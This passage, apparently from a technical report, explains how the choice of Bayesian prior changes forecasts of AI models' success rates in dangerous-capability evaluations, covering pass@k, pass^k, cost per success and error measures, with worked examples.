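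P(at least one success in *k* further attempts) = *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1).

After ten failures in ten trials, averaging over the posterior from a uniform prior gives a 100/111 (90.1%) chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts. Using the observed pass rate of zero gives 0%, and treating the posterior mean of 1/12 as the true pass rate gives 99.98%. The chance that all hundred attempts fail is therefore about 600 times as high with averaging as with the posterior mean alone.

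The plug-in answer is wrong as a forecast because ten failures can't rule out a 5% success rate. A model with that rate fails ten times in a row 60% of the time, yet it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts.

But 90.1% is also hard to believe, and most of it comes from the prior. With no trials at all, the formula gives 100/101, or 99.0%, for any task, however difficult. Ten failures reduce this only to 90.1% because they are weak evidence against low success rates. A model with a 1% success rate would fail all ten trials 90% of the time, and it would still have a 63% chance of at least one success in the next hundred. The uniform prior gives rates below 1% a total probability of 1%, and ten failures raise that to only 10.5%.

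Evidence from other tasks suggests that such low rates are more common than the uniform prior implies. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analysed language models' repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, and repeated attempts to get models to comply with 159 harmful prompts, in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* In most cases, success rates were concentrated near zero. The share of problems with a rate below some small value *x* was roughly proportional to *x*ᵇ, with *b* between 0.19 and 0.37 for the mathematics problems. With *b* = 0.3, dividing *x* by ten only halves the share of problems with rates below it, whereas under a uniform distribution (*b* = 1) the share would also be divided by ten.

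If the evaluator's prior had that shape (Beta(0.3, 1), for example), the forecast after ten failures would be about 50% instead of 90%. The mathematics results are a reason to doubt a forecast that depends on very low pass rates being rare. They don't give a prior for a cyber range, because they came from small models and the value of *b* depends on which problems the researchers chose.

Testing more tasks might not show how often a model would succeed at least once in a longer series of attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that the success counts from running a model *n* times on each of an unlimited number of tasks determine the average pass@*k* up to *k* = *n*, but generally not beyond. Different distributions of success rates can produce exactly the same counts but different average pass@*k* values when *k* is greater than *n*.

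One analysis used published results with 10,000 runs per problem to calculate what 16 runs per problem could have revealed about 1,000 attempts. In four combinations of model and benchmark, the highest possible chance of failing all 1,000 attempts was between 1.5 and more than 2,600 times the lowest. An evaluator who built a prior from past tasks with ten runs each would have the same difficulty forecasting a hundred attempts, because the forecast would depend partly on an assumption about very low success rates that the evaluator couldn't check with those runs.

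So the 90.1% comes more from the uniform prior than from the model's results. The evaluator can defend a weaker conclusion, that ten failures are compatible with a high chance of success for someone who can try a hundred times. Running more trials would help, because the prior would affect the answer much less after a hundred failures. With a uniform prior, the chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts would then be 49.8%.

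### How likely is unbroken success?

Some attackers need to succeed on the first attempt. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives the example of a skilled group, often linked to a state, that targets one specific system. A failure could alert the defenders or permanently close the way in. For someone planning several such attacks, the relevant number may be the probability that all of them succeed, which researchers write as pass^*k*. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes pass^*k*, which measures whether success is consistently reproducible, from pass@*k*, which measures whether retries can rescue a task.

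GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 12 of 12 attempts, so the plug-in chance that the next twelve all succeed is 100%. The combinatorial estimate is also 100%, because the only possible group of twelve runs contains no failures. With a uniform prior, the chance of success is 13/14 on the next attempt, 14/15 on the one after if that succeeds, and so on up to 24/25 on the twelfth. Multiplying these gives a chance of 13/25, or 52%, that all twelve succeed.

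Jensen's inequality works in the opposite direction here, as it does in Laplace's example of the two players. The curve *p*ᵏ gets steeper as *p* rises, so averaging it over the posterior gives a higher answer than inserting the mean. Inserting the posterior mean of 13/14 would put the chance of twelve more successes at only 41%. This method therefore understates the danger when an attacker needs every attempt to succeed and overstates it when one success is enough.

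The 52% is less striking than the 90.1% after ten failures, although the formulas mirror each other. The prior has less influence here because the evaluator is predicting only as many attempts as there were trials. After an unbroken record of any length, the odds are roughly even that it will continue for as long again. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives the equivalent result for software that has run for some time without failing. Some aircraft systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testers with no prior knowledge would need to see a billion failure-free hours to have even a 50% chance of another billion.

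Stronger claims of reliability need longer records. To reach a 90% probability that the next hundred attempts will all succeed, an evaluator using a uniform prior would need 899 successes in a row. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that testers can get very high confidence from a shorter record only if they had strong grounds for it before the test.

### How much does a success cost?

An attacker who can keep trying may care more about the total cost than the number of attempts. Irregular proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. In one of its tests, a model exploited a misused cryptographic scheme in 1.7% of runs, at an average of $3.81 per run, so each success cost about $224. In another, which involved moving through a network and exploiting a known vulnerability, the success rate was 4.16%, the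 average run cost $40.18 and each success cost $965. Many criminals could afford either, and Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such tasks as practically solved.

The measure is most useful for attackers who can try many targets and lose little when they fail. Costs differ between attackers and change as prices fall, and a live system with active defenders may be more expensive to attack than a test range. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that, for ordinary users, repeated attempts at a long task can take too much time and computing power even if one eventually succeeds.

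Expected cost per success is a plug-in estimate. A model with success rate *p* needs an average of 1/*p* attempts to succeed once, and dividing total cost by successes amounts to using *n*/*s* for that average, which is 3.33 attempts for 3 successes in 10. Averaging 1/*p* over the posterior from a uniform prior gives (*n* + 1)/*s*, or 3.67. This is higher than the 3 attempts implied by the posterior mean of 1/3, because low success rates raise the expected number of attempts more than high rates lower it.

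The difference between 3.33 and 3.67 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number. Irregular doesn't give the number of runs behind its 1.7%, but one success in 59 would produce that rate. With a uniform prior, the 95% credible interval for the success rate would range from about 0.4% to 8.9%. At $3.81 a run, the expected cost of a success could be from about $43 to $940.

When the model has never succeeded, the plug-in calculation divides by zero, and the uniform-prior average number of attempts needed for a success is infinite. Even so, after ten failures, the same posterior gives a 50% chance of a success within the next eleven attempts. The average is infinite because of success rates very close to zero. Rates between 0.05% and 0.1% are about half as probable as rates between 0.1% and 0.2%, but they require twice as many attempts, so each range adds about 7.6 attempts to the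 average. Each further halving of the rates adds about 7.6 more, so the total grows without limit.

No real attacker would keep paying forever, so the chance of success within a fixed budget is more informative than an infinite average. At $40.18 a run, $1,000 buys 24 attempts. After ten failures, the uniform prior gives a 24/35, or 69%, chance that at least one of those 24 attempts succeeds, though this forecast, like the one for a hundred attempts, depends heavily on the prior. For unsolved tasks, Irregular suggests a simpler figure, the amount the evaluator spent before stopping, because a task still unsolved after $10,000 of attempts is very different from one abandoned after $2.

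## How much does the choice of prior change the reported number?

Statisticians have proposed several alternatives to the uniform prior for people who know little about a rate in advance. After 10 failures in 10 trials, the predicted chance of success on the next attempt is 8.3% under the uniform prior and lower under the others, one of which gives zero. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the predictions range from 30% to 33.3%.

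### Four priors for an unknown rate

The usual priors are beta distributions with *a* = *b*, which treat success and failure alike. They differ in how much weight they give to success rates near 0 and 1.

The uniform prior, Beta(1,1), treats every success rate as equally likely, as Bayes and Laplace did. But whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. Statisticians often measure a rate by its log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and on that scale the step from 0.1% to 1% is about as large as the step from 1% to 10%. The uniform prior gives rates between 1% and 10% a probability of 9%, but rates between 0.1% and 1% only 0.9%. On the log-odds scale, its density peaks at a rate of 50%. An evaluator who knows nothing about *p* presumably knows nothing about its log-odds either, but no prior can be flat on both scales.

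Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, avoided this conflict with a rule that gives equivalent priors on every scale. It uses the Fisher information, which measures how well a trial distinguishes one rate from others close to it. Let *x* be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The logarithm of the outcome's probability is then *x* log *p* + (1 − *x*) log(1 − *p*), and its slope with respect to *p* is (*x* − *p*)/(*p*(1 − *p*)). The Fisher information is the average of the squared slope. Since (*x* − *p*)² averages *p*(1 − *p*), the variance of one trial, the information is

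*I*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)/[*p*(1 − *p*)]² = 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)).

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is the shape of Beta(1/2,1/2), as *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) sets out. It gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1, where a trial best distinguishes between nearby rates. Changing from *p* to another scale φ multiplies both the square root of the information and a probability density by |d*p*/dφ|, so the rule gives the same prior whichever scale the evaluator starts from.

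Jeffreys' rule has the odd consequence that the prior depends on how the evaluator plans to collect the data. An evaluator who plans to run the model until it first succeeds gets a different prior from one who plans to run it ten times, even though both are testing the same model on the same task.

J. B. S. Haldane's prior, Beta(0,0), is proportional to 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) explains that it is flat in the log-odds, while the Jeffreys prior is flat in the arcsine of 2*p* − 1. E. T. Jaynes argued that a completely ignorant person's prior should keep its shape if all odds are multiplied by the same factor. According to *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017), his reasoning leads only to the Haldane prior.

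The log-odds scale has no ends, so a flat prior on it has infinite total area and is called improper. It still gives a usable posterior, Beta(*s*, *n* − *s*), once the record contains at least one success and one failure, and the mean of that posterior is exactly *s*/*n*. The observed pass rate is therefore also the Bayesian predictive probability of success on the next attempt, under a prior that puts enormous weight near 0 and 1. When every trial has failed, the posterior is improper too and gives no predictive probability. The nearest substitute is the limit of the predictive probabilities under Beta(ε, ε) as ε shrinks towards zero, which is 0%. But priors close to Haldane's lead to extreme conclusions from very little data. With ε = 0.001, a single failure makes the evaluator 99.5% sure that the success rate is below 1%.

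The fourth prior, Beta(1/3,1/3), comes from *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions* (Kerman, 2011). Kerman, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, wanted a default that would leave the true rate about equally likely to be above or below the observed one. The median of Beta(*x*, *y*) is approximately (*x* − 1/3)/(*x* + *y* − 2/3), so with a Beta(*a*, *a*) prior the posterior median is approximately

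(*s* + *a* − 1/3)/(*n* + 2*a* − 2/3),

which equals *s*/*n* when *a* is 1/3. Kerman calls this prior neutral. After one event in 40 trials, it gives a 51% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 40, compared with 73% for the uniform prior, 57% for Jeffreys and 37% for Haldane. But the property holds only when the record contains both successes and failures. If the model never succeeds, the observed rate is zero and the whole posterior lies above it.

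Each prior is neutral by its own standard, and the standards conflict. The uniform prior assigns a total probability of only 1.3% to rates below 0.7% or above 99.3%, while the neutral prior assigns those rates 21.3%. Kerman accepts that "noninformative" is mostly a conventional name. Tötsch and Hoffmann (2020), in *Classifier uncertainty*, consider the same priors for testing classification software on small samples. They call the uniform prior's imaginary observations a questionable assumption but still choose that prior, because Haldane's prior fails when a count is zero and the Jeffreys prior gives some of their measures an implausible U shape.

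In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Kass and Wasserman (1996) describe how Jeffreys first saw default priors as the unique expression of ignorance and later came to see them as conventions. They warn that trusting any default is dangerous when samples are small.

### Where the priors disagree

The table gives the probability that the next attempt succeeds, (*s* + *a*)/(*n* + 2*a*), under each prior. Haldane's entries for records with no successes or no failures are limits.

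| Successes / trials | Uniform (*a* = 1) | Jeffreys (*a* = 1/2) | Neutral (*a* = 1/3) | Haldane (*a* → 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 3 | 20.0% | 12.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
| 0 / 10 | 8.3% | 4.5% | 3.1% | 0% |
| 3 / 10 | 33.3% | 31.8% | 31.3% | 30.0% |
| 12 / 12 | 92.9% | 96.2% | 97.4% | 100% |

Claude Mythos Preview's first record on "The Last Ones" was 3 successes in 10 attempts. The choice of prior changes the predicted chance of success by at most 3.3 percentage points, whereas one more success would have raised the observed pass rate by 10 points. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy, the chance of success also looks similar under every prior, but the chance of failure on the next attempt is 7.1% under the uniform prior and 3.8% under Jeffreys.

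A difference of a few percentage points can change a decision. Suppose a developer's policy requires extra safeguards whenever a model's next attempt at a dangerous task has at least a 5% chance of success. After ten failures in ten trials, the policy requires the safeguards if the evaluator used the uniform prior (8.3%) but not if the evaluator used the Jeffreys prior (4.5%). The two priors lead to opposite decisions whenever the model fails every trial in a set of 10 to 18. Since evaluators often stop at about ten trials, decisions under a real policy could easily depend on the choice of prior, which most readers of the evaluation would never notice.

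When there are no successes, running more trials reduces the gap in percentage points between the two priors' answers but not the ratio. After *n* failures, the uniform prior gives 1/(*n* + 2) and the Jeffreys prior gives 1/(2*n* + 2). The uniform answer is 1.83 times the Jeffreys answer after ten failures and 1.98 times after a hundred, and the ratio approaches 2 as *n* grows. This is because the answer is close to *a*/*n* for large *n*, where *a* is the prior's first beta parameter (1 for the uniform and 1/2 for the Jeffreys), so doubling *a* roughly doubles the answer. Getting below a stricter threshold of one in a thousand would take 500 straight failures with the Jeffreys prior and 999 with the uniform. A single success makes the ratio considerably smaller. After 1 success in 100 trials, the uniform prior gives 2.0% and the Jeffreys prior gives 1.5%.

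The choice of prior matters most when forecasting many attempts after a record of only failures. After ten failures, the chance of at least one success in the next hundred attempts is 90.1% under the uniform prior, 69.5% under Jeffreys and 55.0% under the neutral prior. The priors differ mainly in how much weight they give to rates well below 1%, and ten failures provide little evidence about those rates. The priors also differ in the weight they give to rates near 100%, which matters after an unbroken record of success. After 12 successes in 12 trials, the chance that the next twelve all succeed is 52% under the uniform prior and 71% under Jeffreys. The choice matters less after mixed results. After 3 successes in 10 trials, the chance of at least one success in the next five is 81.9% under the uniform prior and 79.7% under Jeffreys.

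Using a similar example, Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) argue in *The prior can often only be understood in the context of the likelihood* that an analyst can use almost any default prior if 40 of 75 trials succeed, but needs more care if all 75 succeed, at least where the difference between 90%, 99% and 99.9% matters. After 40 successes in 75 trials, the uniform and Jeffreys priors both give a 53% chance of success on the next trial. After 75 in 75, the uniform prior gives a 1.3% chance of failure and the Jeffreys prior gives 0.7%.

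They also reject the common view that a uniform prior is the safe choice when in doubt. One of their examples is a survey of about 3,000 people that appeared to show that the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters. With a uniform prior on the difference, the probability that such parents are more likely to have daughters is 99.2%. Known differences in sex ratios between groups are mostly below one point, and a prior that reflects this reduces the estimated difference to about 0.2 points. The uniform prior gave a misleading result because it treated large differences as just as plausible as small ones. For a task that no model has ever solved, a uniform prior on the success rate likewise treats a rate between 80% and 90% as just as plausible as one below 10%.

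### The dispute over zero events

Medical statisticians have long argued about this problem, because a drug trial or a surgeon's record often contains no bad outcomes. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue that no default prior is suitable in such cases. They object that the standard defaults give different results, and that all of them assign a 50% prior probability to rates above one half, which is absurd for most rare events. They recommend an informative prior instead, one that expresses what people already know about the rate.

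Winkler and colleagues' main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that makes parts of the body show up better in medical scans. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 0.15% of patients, and the first 167 patients given the new one had none. With a uniform prior, the next patient's estimated risk is 0.59%, almost four times that of the old agent, and with the Jeffreys prior it is 0.30%. Winkler and colleagues start from a prior mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. They fit a beta distribution, Beta(0.042, 27.96), to these two judgements and get a risk of 0.022% for the next patient.

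That answer is only a seventh of the prior mean, which is a large drop given that a drug exactly as risky as the old one would produce no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time. The drop comes from the small value of *a*. With *a* = 0.042, the prior is so concentrated near zero that it gives more than half of its probability to risks below one in a hundred million. Few doctors would believe that of a new drug, and neither of the two judgements implies it. When Kerman fitted a prior in a similar way to data on side effects, two quite different beta distributions matched the same mean and 95th percentile, one with *a* = 0.042 and the other with *a* = 0.224.

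Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes–Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, disagreed with Winkler and colleagues. By Kerman's account, they criticised priors with *a* or *b* below 1, especially those close to zero, and showed by example that such priors can influence the posterior too much. This criticism would apply to the Jeffreys prior as well as the one for the contrast agent. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), the same three favoured the uniform prior among the defaults, partly because the upper limit it gives for an event that has never occurred agrees with a long-standing rule of thumb.

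The uniform prior is open to a similar charge. After one event in a large number of trials, it gives a 74% probability that the true rate is higher than the observed one. Kerman attributes its reputation for caution to the way it pulls every estimate towards 50%. Overestimating a dangerous capability is often the safer error, but a high estimate for an old model also makes progress look slower. If one model fails ten times in ten and its successor succeeds three times in ten, the estimated chance of success rises fourfold under the uniform prior (8.3% to 33.3%) and sevenfold under Jeffreys (4.5% to 31.8%). Winkler and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a deliberately high estimate of a test's false-positive rate makes a newborn's positive result look less worrying than it should.

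No beta prior allows for a model that can't do the task. Jeffreys dealt with this by setting aside part of the prior for success rates of exactly 0 and exactly 1. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) works through a version that gives each of these two rates a probability of 25% and spreads the remaining 50% evenly in between. After ten straight failures, the probability that the model can never succeed is 11/13, or 84.6%. The chance of success on the next attempt is 1.3%, compared with 8.3% under a uniform prior, and the chance of at least one success in the next hundred is 13.9%, compared with 90.1%.

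The same paper calls Jeffreys's construction ingenious but ad hoc, and the 25% is hard to defend. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so its success rate on a task may never be exactly zero. But the rate could be so low that nobody would ever see a success, and for most decisions that would be equivalent to zero. The dispute has continued. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen propose another way to set aside probability for the extremes when every trial has the same outcome in *On the Certainty of an Inductive Inference* (2024).

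### Several priors, or a whole set

The simplest remedy is to report the probability under more than one prior. For 3 successes in 10 trials, an evaluator could report 33% with the uniform prior and 32% with Jeffreys, and readers would see that the choice hardly matters. For 0 in 10, the figures would be 8.3% and 4.5%, and readers would see that the verdict can depend on the prior. Reporting both takes little extra work, but the developer in the threshold example still wouldn't know whether to add the safeguards.

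*Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors* (2009) suggests finding the borderline priors, at which the decision would change, and asking an expert whether they are plausible. With a 5% threshold and ten failures in ten trials, the borderline prior of the form Beta(1, *b*) is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. An evaluator who uses this family and gave the model more than a 10% chance of success before the trials should conclude that its predictive probability of success is still above the threshold. This makes disagreement about the prior easier to discuss, since people who know the task can argue about whether 10% was reasonable. But the 10% cutoff applies only when *a*, the first parameter of the beta prior, is 1. When *a* is 1/2, the predictive probability is below 5% for every possible *b*, so the expert would also have to judge how common very low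 success rates are.

Another approach, which statisticians call imprecise probability, is to use a set of priors and report the lowest and highest answers. Picard and Vander Wiel (2017), in *Accommodating Uncertainty in Prior Distributions*, show why a single prior can mislead, using 25 tests at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which an anvil fell on detonators from various heights. They turned a scientist's rough guesses into one precise prior, which gave a probability of 0.452161 that the detonator type met its safety requirement. They printed all six decimal places to show how illusory the precision was. Many other priors would have fitted the scientist's guesses equally well, so they recommend calculating the range of answers across a set of acceptable priors.

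*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI. Its introductory example is a coin that lands heads 3 times in 10 tosses, with a set containing every beta prior with *a* and *b* between 1 and 3. The chance of heads on the next toss then lies between 4/14 (28.6%) and 6/14 (42.9%). The paper prints a narrower range, 0.31 to 0.38, which doesn't match that set.

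The range depends on which priors the set includes. For ten failures in ten trials, the same set gives 7.1% to 21.4%, which is entirely above the 5% threshold only because the set leaves out the Jeffreys prior. A set of symmetric priors with *a* between 1/3 and 1 gives 3.1% to 8.3%, which falls on both sides of the threshold. If the set includes priors with *a* arbitrarily close to zero, the bottom of the range is 0% however many times the model fails. Picard and Vander Wiel acknowledge the weakness that two almost identical priors can fall on opposite sides of the set's boundary. Reporting a range is still more honest than reporting a single number when people disagree about the prior, but the evaluator has to explain why the set includes some priors and not others.

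### Priors from earlier models

An evaluator who has tested earlier models on the same task, or the same model on many similar tasks, can base a prior on those results. Nuclear engineers have long used this approach in probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), their standard method for assessing accident risk, because important components rarely fail and each plant has only a short record of its own. Kelly, Youngblood and Vedros (2010), in *Minimally Informative Prior Distributions for PSA*, compare several priors for a pump that fails to start about once in a thousand attempts across the industry.

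The engineers most often use a prior that keeps the industry average as its mean and otherwise stays as close as possible to the Jeffreys prior. For the pump, it is approximately Beta(0.498, 498). If a pump starts 50 times without a failure, this prior gives a 0.09% chance that it fails next time, while the plain Jeffreys prior gives 1%. The lower figure is more believable for an ordinary pump. But if the pump fails 25 times in 50, the industry-based prior still gives only about a 5% chance that it fails next time. Kelly and colleagues warn that old information can dominate new data in this way when the thing being measured changes over time.

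AI models change much faster than pumps. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in 11 of 11 completed attempts. If the older model had failed ten times and AISI had added those failures to a uniform prior for the new one, the resulting prior, Beta(1, 11), would have put the probability of eleven straight successes at about one in 700,000. Even after seeing all eleven, AISI would have reported only a 52% chance of success on the next attempt, compared with 92% from the uniform prior alone.

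An evaluator who includes older models' results in the prior can limit their influence by giving them less weight. Kerman advises analysts never to take earlier data at face value, even from a similar clinical trial, because conditions vary between trials. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed all ten of their longest attempts at "The Last Ones". If an evaluator adds all twenty failures to a uniform prior, Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 give a 12.5% chance of success on the next attempt. Counting each old failure as a tenth of a failure raises this to 28.6%. The right discount depends on how much the new model improves on the old ones, which is largely what the evaluation is meant to measure.

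With a more flexible prior, the weight given to old results depends on the new ones. Kelly and colleagues test a heavy-tailed prior, which leaves a reasonable amount of probability far from the industry average. For a pump that has failed at most once in 50 attempts, the industry average still pulls the estimate down, but with two or more failures the estimate switches to relying mainly on the pump's own record.

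An evaluator can get a similar effect by mixing two priors, one based on the old models' failures and one uniform. The estimate can then rise quickly after a sudden improvement while still taking a long history of failure into account. Suppose that, before testing Mythos Preview, an evaluator thought it equally likely that the model would resemble its predecessors, whose twenty failures give a Beta(1, 21) prior, or that their record would be irrelevant, which gives a uniform prior. Three successes in ten trials are about 4.5 times as probable under the uniform prior, so the weight on the Beta(1, 21) prior falls from 50% to 18%, and the predictive probability is 29.6%. If the model had instead failed all ten trials, that weight would have risen to 88%, and the predictive probability would have been 3.7%.

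It still requires a judgement about how likely a sudden improvement is. An evaluator who gave the old record a weight of only 10% would get 6.0% after ten failures, which is above the 5% threshold. With so few trials, an evaluator who picks the weight after seeing the results can also pick which side of the threshold the reported number falls on. The evaluator should therefore settle the weight before running the trials and publish the reasons for it. Gelman and colleagues accept that analysts often choose or revise a prior after seeing the data, but point out that the analyst must then justify the choice without reference to those data.

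## Is the predictive probability more accurate than the observed pass rate?

The predictive probability is sometimes more accurate. After ten trials, the predictive probability from a uniform prior tends to be closer to the true success rate when the model both succeeds and fails fairly often. The observed pass rate tends to be closer when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. The answer also depends on how the evaluator measures error. Forecasting 0% for something that turns out to be possible gets a small penalty under squared error but an infinite one under log loss.

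### Typical error after ten trials

The observed pass rate is unbiased, so its average over many repeated evaluations equals the true rate *p*. The predictive probability under a uniform prior averages (*np* + 1)/(*n* + 2) over evaluations of *n* trials, which is too high when *p* is below 50% and too low when it is above. For a model with a true rate of 1%, it averages 9.2% over ten-trial evaluations. But it varies less from one evaluation to the next than the observed pass rate does, because each additional success in ten trials raises it by 1/12 instead of 1/10.

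Mean squared error takes both problems into account. It is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true rate, and it equals the variance of the estimate plus the square of its bias. For the observed pass rate, it is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*,

and for the uniform-prior predictive probability, it is

[*np*(1 − *p*) + (1 − 2*p*)²]/(*n* + 2)².

With ten trials, the predictive probability from a uniform prior has a smaller error than the observed pass rate only if the true pass rate *p* is between about 14% and 86%. Running more trials barely changes this range, but both errors shrink and become nearly equal, so the choice matters less. The table gives the root mean squared error after ten trials, in percentage points.

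| True success rate | Observed pass rate | Jeffreys prior | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.1 | 5.3 | 8.6 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.4 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 9.4 | 10.3 |
| 30% | 14.5 | 13.3 | 12.5 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 14.4 | 13.2 |

At a true rate of 1%, about 90% of ten-trial evaluations end with no successes. The observed pass rate is then 0%, one percentage point too low, while the uniform prior gives 8.3%, more than seven points too high. At a true rate of 30%, the uniform prior is more accurate, and an evaluator using the observed pass rate would need 13 or 14 trials to match its accuracy with ten. The Jeffreys prior is a compromise, with a smaller error than the observed pass rate for true rates between about 9% and 91%.

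The comparison is the same if the evaluator scores each forecast by its squared difference from the next attempt's outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average score for a forecast *r* is (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term doesn't depend on the forecast, but it is large. At a true rate of 30%, the average score is 0.231 for the observed pass rate and 0.226 for the uniform prior, so it would take a great many outcomes to tell which method was better.

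Which method is more accurate overall depends on the true pass rates that evaluators encounter. As Hariri and colleagues note, the posterior mean has the smallest possible average squared error when the true rates follow the prior. If every rate between 0 and 1 were equally common, the root-mean-square error after ten trials would be 11.8 percentage points with the uniform prior and 12.9 with the observed pass rate. If the rates instead followed Beta(0.3, 1), the shape suggested earlier by repeated attempts at mathematics problems, the error would be 10.5 with the uniform prior and 10.0 with the observed pass rate, so the observed pass rate can be slightly more accurate for tasks that models rarely solve. Using Beta(0.3, 1) as the prior would reduce the error to 9.4.

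### The penalty for certainty

A forecast of 0% when the true rate is 1% is nearly right under squared error, but not under logarithmic scoring. The logarithmic penalty for a forecast success probability of *r* is −log *r* if the attempt succeeds and −log(1 − *r*) if it fails. After ten failures, the uniform-prior forecast of 8.3% receives a penalty of 0.09 if the next attempt fails and 2.48 if it succeeds, using natural logarithms. The plug-in forecast of 0% receives no penalty if the attempt fails, but an infinite one if it succeeds.

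The average penalty for the plug-in forecast is therefore infinite for any true rate strictly between 0 and 1, however many trials the evaluator runs, because there is always some chance that every trial has the same outcome and the next attempt has the opposite one. With ten trials, the probability of this is at most about 3.5%. Whether to judge the forecast by such a rare event depends on what the forecast is for.

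The statistician John Aitchison gave a general argument for predictive distributions in *Goodness of prediction fit* (1975). He measured a forecast by its average extra logarithmic penalty compared with a forecaster who knows the truth, a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one averages this over the prior and over the data that might arise, the posterior predictive distribution has the smallest divergence of any forecast based on the same data. For a single attempt, the proof takes two lines. Let *m* be the posterior mean of the success rate. The expected penalty for reporting *r* is

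−*m* log *r* − (1 − *m*) log(1 − *r*),

and its slope, −*m*/*r* + (1 − *m*)/(1 − *r*), is zero only when *r* = *m*. Any other report, including *s*/*n*, has a higher expected penalty.

This argument shows that an evaluator who accepts a prior should report the predictive probability that follows from it, but not that the uniform prior is a good one. Suppose that, after ten failures, one evaluator reports the 8.3% implied by the uniform prior and another replaces the observed 0% with 1%. Under logarithmic scoring, the 1% forecast has the lower expected penalty whenever the true rate is below 3.5%. Any forecast above zero avoids an infinite penalty when a trial succeeds, but the best forecast depends on how common very low success rates are.

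McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024) examine forecasts made by raising the likelihood to a power τ before applying Bayes' rule. For success counts, this is equivalent to counting every trial τ times. With a uniform prior and *s* successes in *n* trials, the chance of success on the next attempt becomes (τ*s* + 1)/(τ*n* + 2). Setting τ to 0 gives the forecast from the prior alone, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating. As τ grows, the forecast approaches the plug-in estimate, *s*/*n*. After ten failures and no successes, the forecast is 14.3% when τ is 1/2, 8.3% when τ is 1 and 0.1% when τ is 100.

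Their example of plug-in failure is a process that succeeds more than half the time but happens to fail in all *n* trials, which has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the true success rate is *p*. The plug-in forecast is then that every future attempt will fail, which is the worst possible forecast, and any finite τ would have done better. A process with a true rate of 60% fails every trial in 6.4% of three-trial evaluations but in only about one in 10,000 ten-trial evaluations. With ten trials, a more realistic problem is a model with a true rate of 20%, which fails every trial in 10.7% of evaluations.

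The main result of McLatchie and colleagues is less favourable to averaging. They prove that all the forecasts in the family become practically the same as data accumulate, and they conclude that uncertainty about the parameter matters less for prediction than the data and the choice of model. The benefit of averaging can be modest even with small samples. For measurements with normally distributed noise of known size and a flat prior on the mean, their formula gives an average divergence after ten observations of 0.0500 for the plug-in forecast and 0.0477 for the Bayesian one, a difference of about 5%. The penalty is infinite for success counts because the plug-in estimate can be exactly 0% or 100%.

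Each way of measuring error suits a different use. Lack of bias matters most when someone adds up results, because a consistent error grows with the number of tasks. If a model has a true rate of 1% on each of a hundred tasks, one attempt at each should produce one success on average. The observed pass rates from ten trials per task would add up to about one, while the predictive probabilities under a uniform prior would add up to about nine. Squared error suits estimates of the rate itself, when an error of five points matters equally anywhere on the scale. Logarithmic scoring suits warnings, where the most serious mistake is to say that something possible cannot happen.

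### Do the intervals contain the true rate?

The interval reported beside the estimate can also be inaccurate. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested several ways of calculating it (this is Laurence Aitchison, not the Aitchison of the 1975 paper). They mainly criticized the textbook formula, which gives a 95% interval of *r* ± 1.96 × √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *r* is the pass rate. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a normal distribution.

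The researchers simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 trials. For each size, they drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution and generated 200 sets of results at each rate, for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They then measured each method's coverage, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. Each trial represented a benchmark question, but the same mathematics applies to repeated runs of one task.

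Even with 100 trials, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to see how much the pass rate varies, also fell short of 95%. Both methods give an interval of zero width when every trial has the same outcome. For GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on Zero Energy, for example, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%. If all true rates are equally likely, 2 in 11 evaluations with ten trials end in all successes or all failures, so the textbook formula's coverage can't exceed 82% at any confidence level. With three trials, the limit is 50%.

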